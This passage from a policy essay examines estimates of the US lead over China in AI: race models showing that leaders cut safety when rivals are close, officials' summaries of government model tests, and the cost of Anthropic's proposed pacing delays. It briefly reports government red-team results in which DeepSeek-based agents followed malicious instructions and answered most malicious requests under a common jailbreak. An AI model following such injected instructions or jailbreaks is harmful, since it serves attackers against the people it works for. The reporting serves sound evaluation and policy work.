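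s ≤ Δ ÷ e

so the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster risk, nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
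| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is usually highest when they know their rivals' capabilities, because the leader then takes risks whenever the second team is close. If teams know only their own capability, a winner that took risks must be a weak team that faced even weaker ones, which becomes rare as µ grows. The fourth row is an exception to the usual pattern because halving the enmity doubles the level of safety a leader can keep at a given gap. Knowing rivals' capabilities also becomes more dangerous with more competitors. In the first row, having five teams instead of two would raise the last figure from 67% to 83%.

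Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If two states' scores are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if *m* is 2, to 73% if *m* is 10 and to 99% if *m* is 50.

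States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, presumably because cutting corners gains a state too little to be worth the risk.

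Whether a published estimate of the gap makes a race more dangerous depends partly on the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive language models look like iterations, which suggests that the AI race is the more dangerous kind, but nobody has measured its decisiveness.

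Their historical example is the overestimate of Germany's effort to build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support it if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Real officials never fit any of these three cases exactly, because an intelligence estimate gives them partial knowledge. They may also know a rival's position without knowing what it is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would stop developing a dangerous technology if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When the companies can't reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first. News that a rival has stopped could therefore make a race safer even when news of its position would not.

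Telling a rival that it is far behind may also do harm. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind was what drove players to take risks. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring, because a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a front-runner may race if it is sure of winning, while uncertainty about who would win can make a moratorium attractive to both countries.

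### Lutnick's summaries of CAISI's reports

American officials have publicly expressed more confidence than the testers that China is behind. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that its weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI had tested only American and Chinese models, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general.

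The evidence against DeepSeek's security was strong. According to NIST, agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. That model also answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. But NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick left this out, and someone who heard only "American AI dominates" would not have guessed that downloads were growing so fast.

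In July 2026, after the British and American institutes' joint report on Kimi K3, Lutnick posted that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". That was true of cyber skills, but he didn't mention that the institutes had tested nothing else or that they had called the assessment preliminary. He also credited the American lead to the country's innovators, though benchmarks don't measure what causes a lead.

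Both summaries were right about who was ahead but left out the limits on that claim. They could have made officials complacent, but no known decision relied on either.

### The same lead as comfort and as alarm

When Washington introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, some experts put the American lead in AI at three years or more, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* Estimates have since fallen to months, and supporters of the controls have used the smaller figures too.

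Anthropic's arguments are an example. In early 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security policy, told senators that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described a substantial American lead in computing but Chinese laboratories that were "not far behind" on models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation.

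This is consistent, since a country may want to protect a large lead and to widen a small one. But if an advocate would recommend the same policy whether the lead is three years or six months, the recommendation doesn't depend on the estimate. Officials could ask what size of lead would change the recommendation. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would slow, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

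A large lead can also be a reason to relax. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass three export-control bills. These positions are consistent if the country gives up part of its lead for safety and uses the controls to regain some of it.

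The same figure can also mean different things. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. In November he wrote that American companies were "rarely more than" 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first statement estimates the gap in cyber capabilities, while the second gives a usual upper limit on the gap between models in general.

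Axios contrasted the May figure with K3, released ten weeks later, to show how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3 was weak at hacking, so its release did little to contradict an estimate about cyber skills.

### Washington after July 2026

Within a week of K3's release, Chow reported that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" and that Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," though his report had announced that China had caught up and its title expressed no doubt.

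Seth's article on new export-control bills and a White House cybersecurity initiative came out as K3 was being released, but the plans it described were already under way, so K3 didn't cause them. K3 may have strengthened support for them afterwards. An estimate's influence on a decision is documented when the decision came later and the decision-makers gave the estimate as a reason, as in the first row of the table.

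| Estimate or claim | Decision | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei already offered systems comparable to Nvidia's H200 (late 2025) | Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China | Bloomberg reported that this was why he decided to |
| Kimi K3 had nearly closed the gap (July 2026) | Congress prepared export-control bills | None at the start, because the bills came first |
| Kimi K3 had nearly closed the gap (July 2026) | Three agencies published the distillation advisory in September | Possible, but the White House had made the accusation in April |
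| American companies are rarely over 6–12 months ahead (November 2026) | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Amodei used the lead to show the delay's cost, and gave security and alignment as the reasons |

Decisions can also stay in place after the estimates behind them are out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world shortly after its release, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

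### Which mistake is worse

Many people in Washington think underestimating China is the greater danger. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters in June that China might well have very good private models and that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume Americans had the best. The chip shortage makes it unlikely that China's best private model is ahead of America's, but Stamos is right that outsiders can't rule it out.

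Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a safety argument for the same view in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that China has a clear path to being competitive and that every month of lead matters, because a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Officials who underestimate China and neglect their lead may end up in such a race. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) opposed Amodei's proposals to slow down because he thought Beijing would benefit.

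The opposite worry is that exaggerating China's progress makes Americans reckless. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities an American lead must cover, how large it must be, how long it must last, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while insisting that one's own country must have it first.

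As with the missile gap and Iraq, which mistake is worse depends on what officials would do with the estimate. Protecting a model's weights from theft is useful even if China is far behind, but shortening safety tests in that case would be harmful. So if the analysts in the example say "unlikely", the president should protect the weights at once, whatever probability they mean by it, and ask for a better estimate before deciding whether to shorten the tests.

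Beijing makes its own charge of exaggeration. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, accuses the United States of "threat inflation" to help its industry and justify export controls.

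The newspaper's best evidence is a Wired report that a group with ties to technology investors offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat. Its case against the government is weaker. It calls the 2026 threat assessment "hysterical", but the passage on China's AI was about three sentences long. It also attributes the phrase "most influential AI power" to that assessment, when the phrase comes from the 2025 edition. CAISI is an odd target, because an agency trying to inflate the threat would not have reported that DeepSeek was behind.

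The charge still has some merit against people who call any gap an emergency. Chinese officials also have a reason to make it, since they want the export controls lifted.

### How much delay a lead allows

Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, argued at Harvard in October 2026 that the United States should keep its AI lead without giving up safety. He put the lead at "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead mainly to chips, and said perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety. He thought guardrails could speed up innovation by winning public trust.

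Sullivan's figure is within the range of published estimates, though he didn't name a measure. His account of the chips is less certain. He said China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia but has an effective share closer to 40% through smuggling and remote access. The first figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, but the second depends on smuggling and rentals that nobody can count well. He also didn't say how much of the six months he would spend on safety, which is the hard part of his argument.

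In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks, and that the United States could keep its lead if the slowdown was coordinated. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In it, he rejected a full pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on using AI to improve AI.

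Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead over China and 45% of the 93 days that Raschka counted in December. But those percentages overstate how much of its lead the country would lose. The national lead depends on the best American model, so if Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI or Google can maintain it. Delaying one stage of training by six weeks also doesn't delay AI progress by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long various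 measures would delay particular milestones. The last two columns below compare those delays with possible American leads.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | under 2% | about 3% |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | 8% | 15% |
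| Same | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 15% | 31% |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months | 33% | 67% |
| Same | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 58–83% | more than all of it |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggested the longer one for legislation. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. The shares also assume that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed. If their progress depends heavily on distilling American models, slowing the American frontier would slow them too, and the delay would reduce the American lead by less. Confidence in estimates of that dependence is low, which makes it much harder to judge how long the United States could pause without giving up too much of its lead.

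The table shows why the size of the lead matters. The longer wait would use up most or all of a three-month lead, but a country with a one-year lead could wait that long and still be ahead. Amodei's "year or two" is longer than any recent estimate of the lead, so it would need Chinese cooperation or something else that slowed China. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

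### Helping leaders use estimates

The president in the example needs numbers, so her analysts could give her the chance that a Chinese company is within one, three, six and twelve months, perhaps 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. She could then apply whatever threshold a decision called for. If they can't narrow the three-month figure beyond 25–40%, they should tell her, so that she knows the evidence doesn't settle her question but another two weeks of collection might. They should give her the figures before they learn her threshold, so that nobody is tempted to shift the estimate across it.

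She should also see disagreements. If one agency puts the chance at 15% and another at 50%, the average is 32.5%, just below her threshold. A joint report that said only "unlikely" would hide that one agency's estimate supports shortening the tests. At Harvard, Sullivan's six-month figure came alongside the view of Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, that the race was increasingly "neck and neck". A listener who heard both would at least ask what each was measuring. Leaders can pick the dissent they like, though, so a dissenting agency should give its reasons and its record of past forecasts.

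Joint testing with allies makes it harder for one government to shape a result. British testers put their names to the published caveats on Kimi K3, but Lutnick still left the caveats out of his post. The institutes could write a two-sentence summary for ministers to quote, with the main limitation in the second sentence. However, joint tests can't cover unreleased models, and Beijing is unlikely to regard Britain as neutral.

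In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Judging by the race models, reporting incidents is a better place to start than comparing capabilities, since two hostile countries that learn they are equally capable may both cut safety. Each country would gain more from knowing whether the other had stopped a dangerous project than from knowing how capable the other's AI is.

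Such promises are hard to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay might just be the normal gap between training runs, and Chinese officials would have even less reason to trust that it was deliberate. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access employees have. That could answer the commenter's question, but Beijing would also have to trust the evaluators and admit some of its own. Sullivan doubts that China is ready for an agreement on pacing, though he expects diplomacy of some kind.

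Hacking by AI agents is a promising first subject for the hotline, because both governments fear it. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI was making it easier to find and exploit software flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples, according to ABC News.
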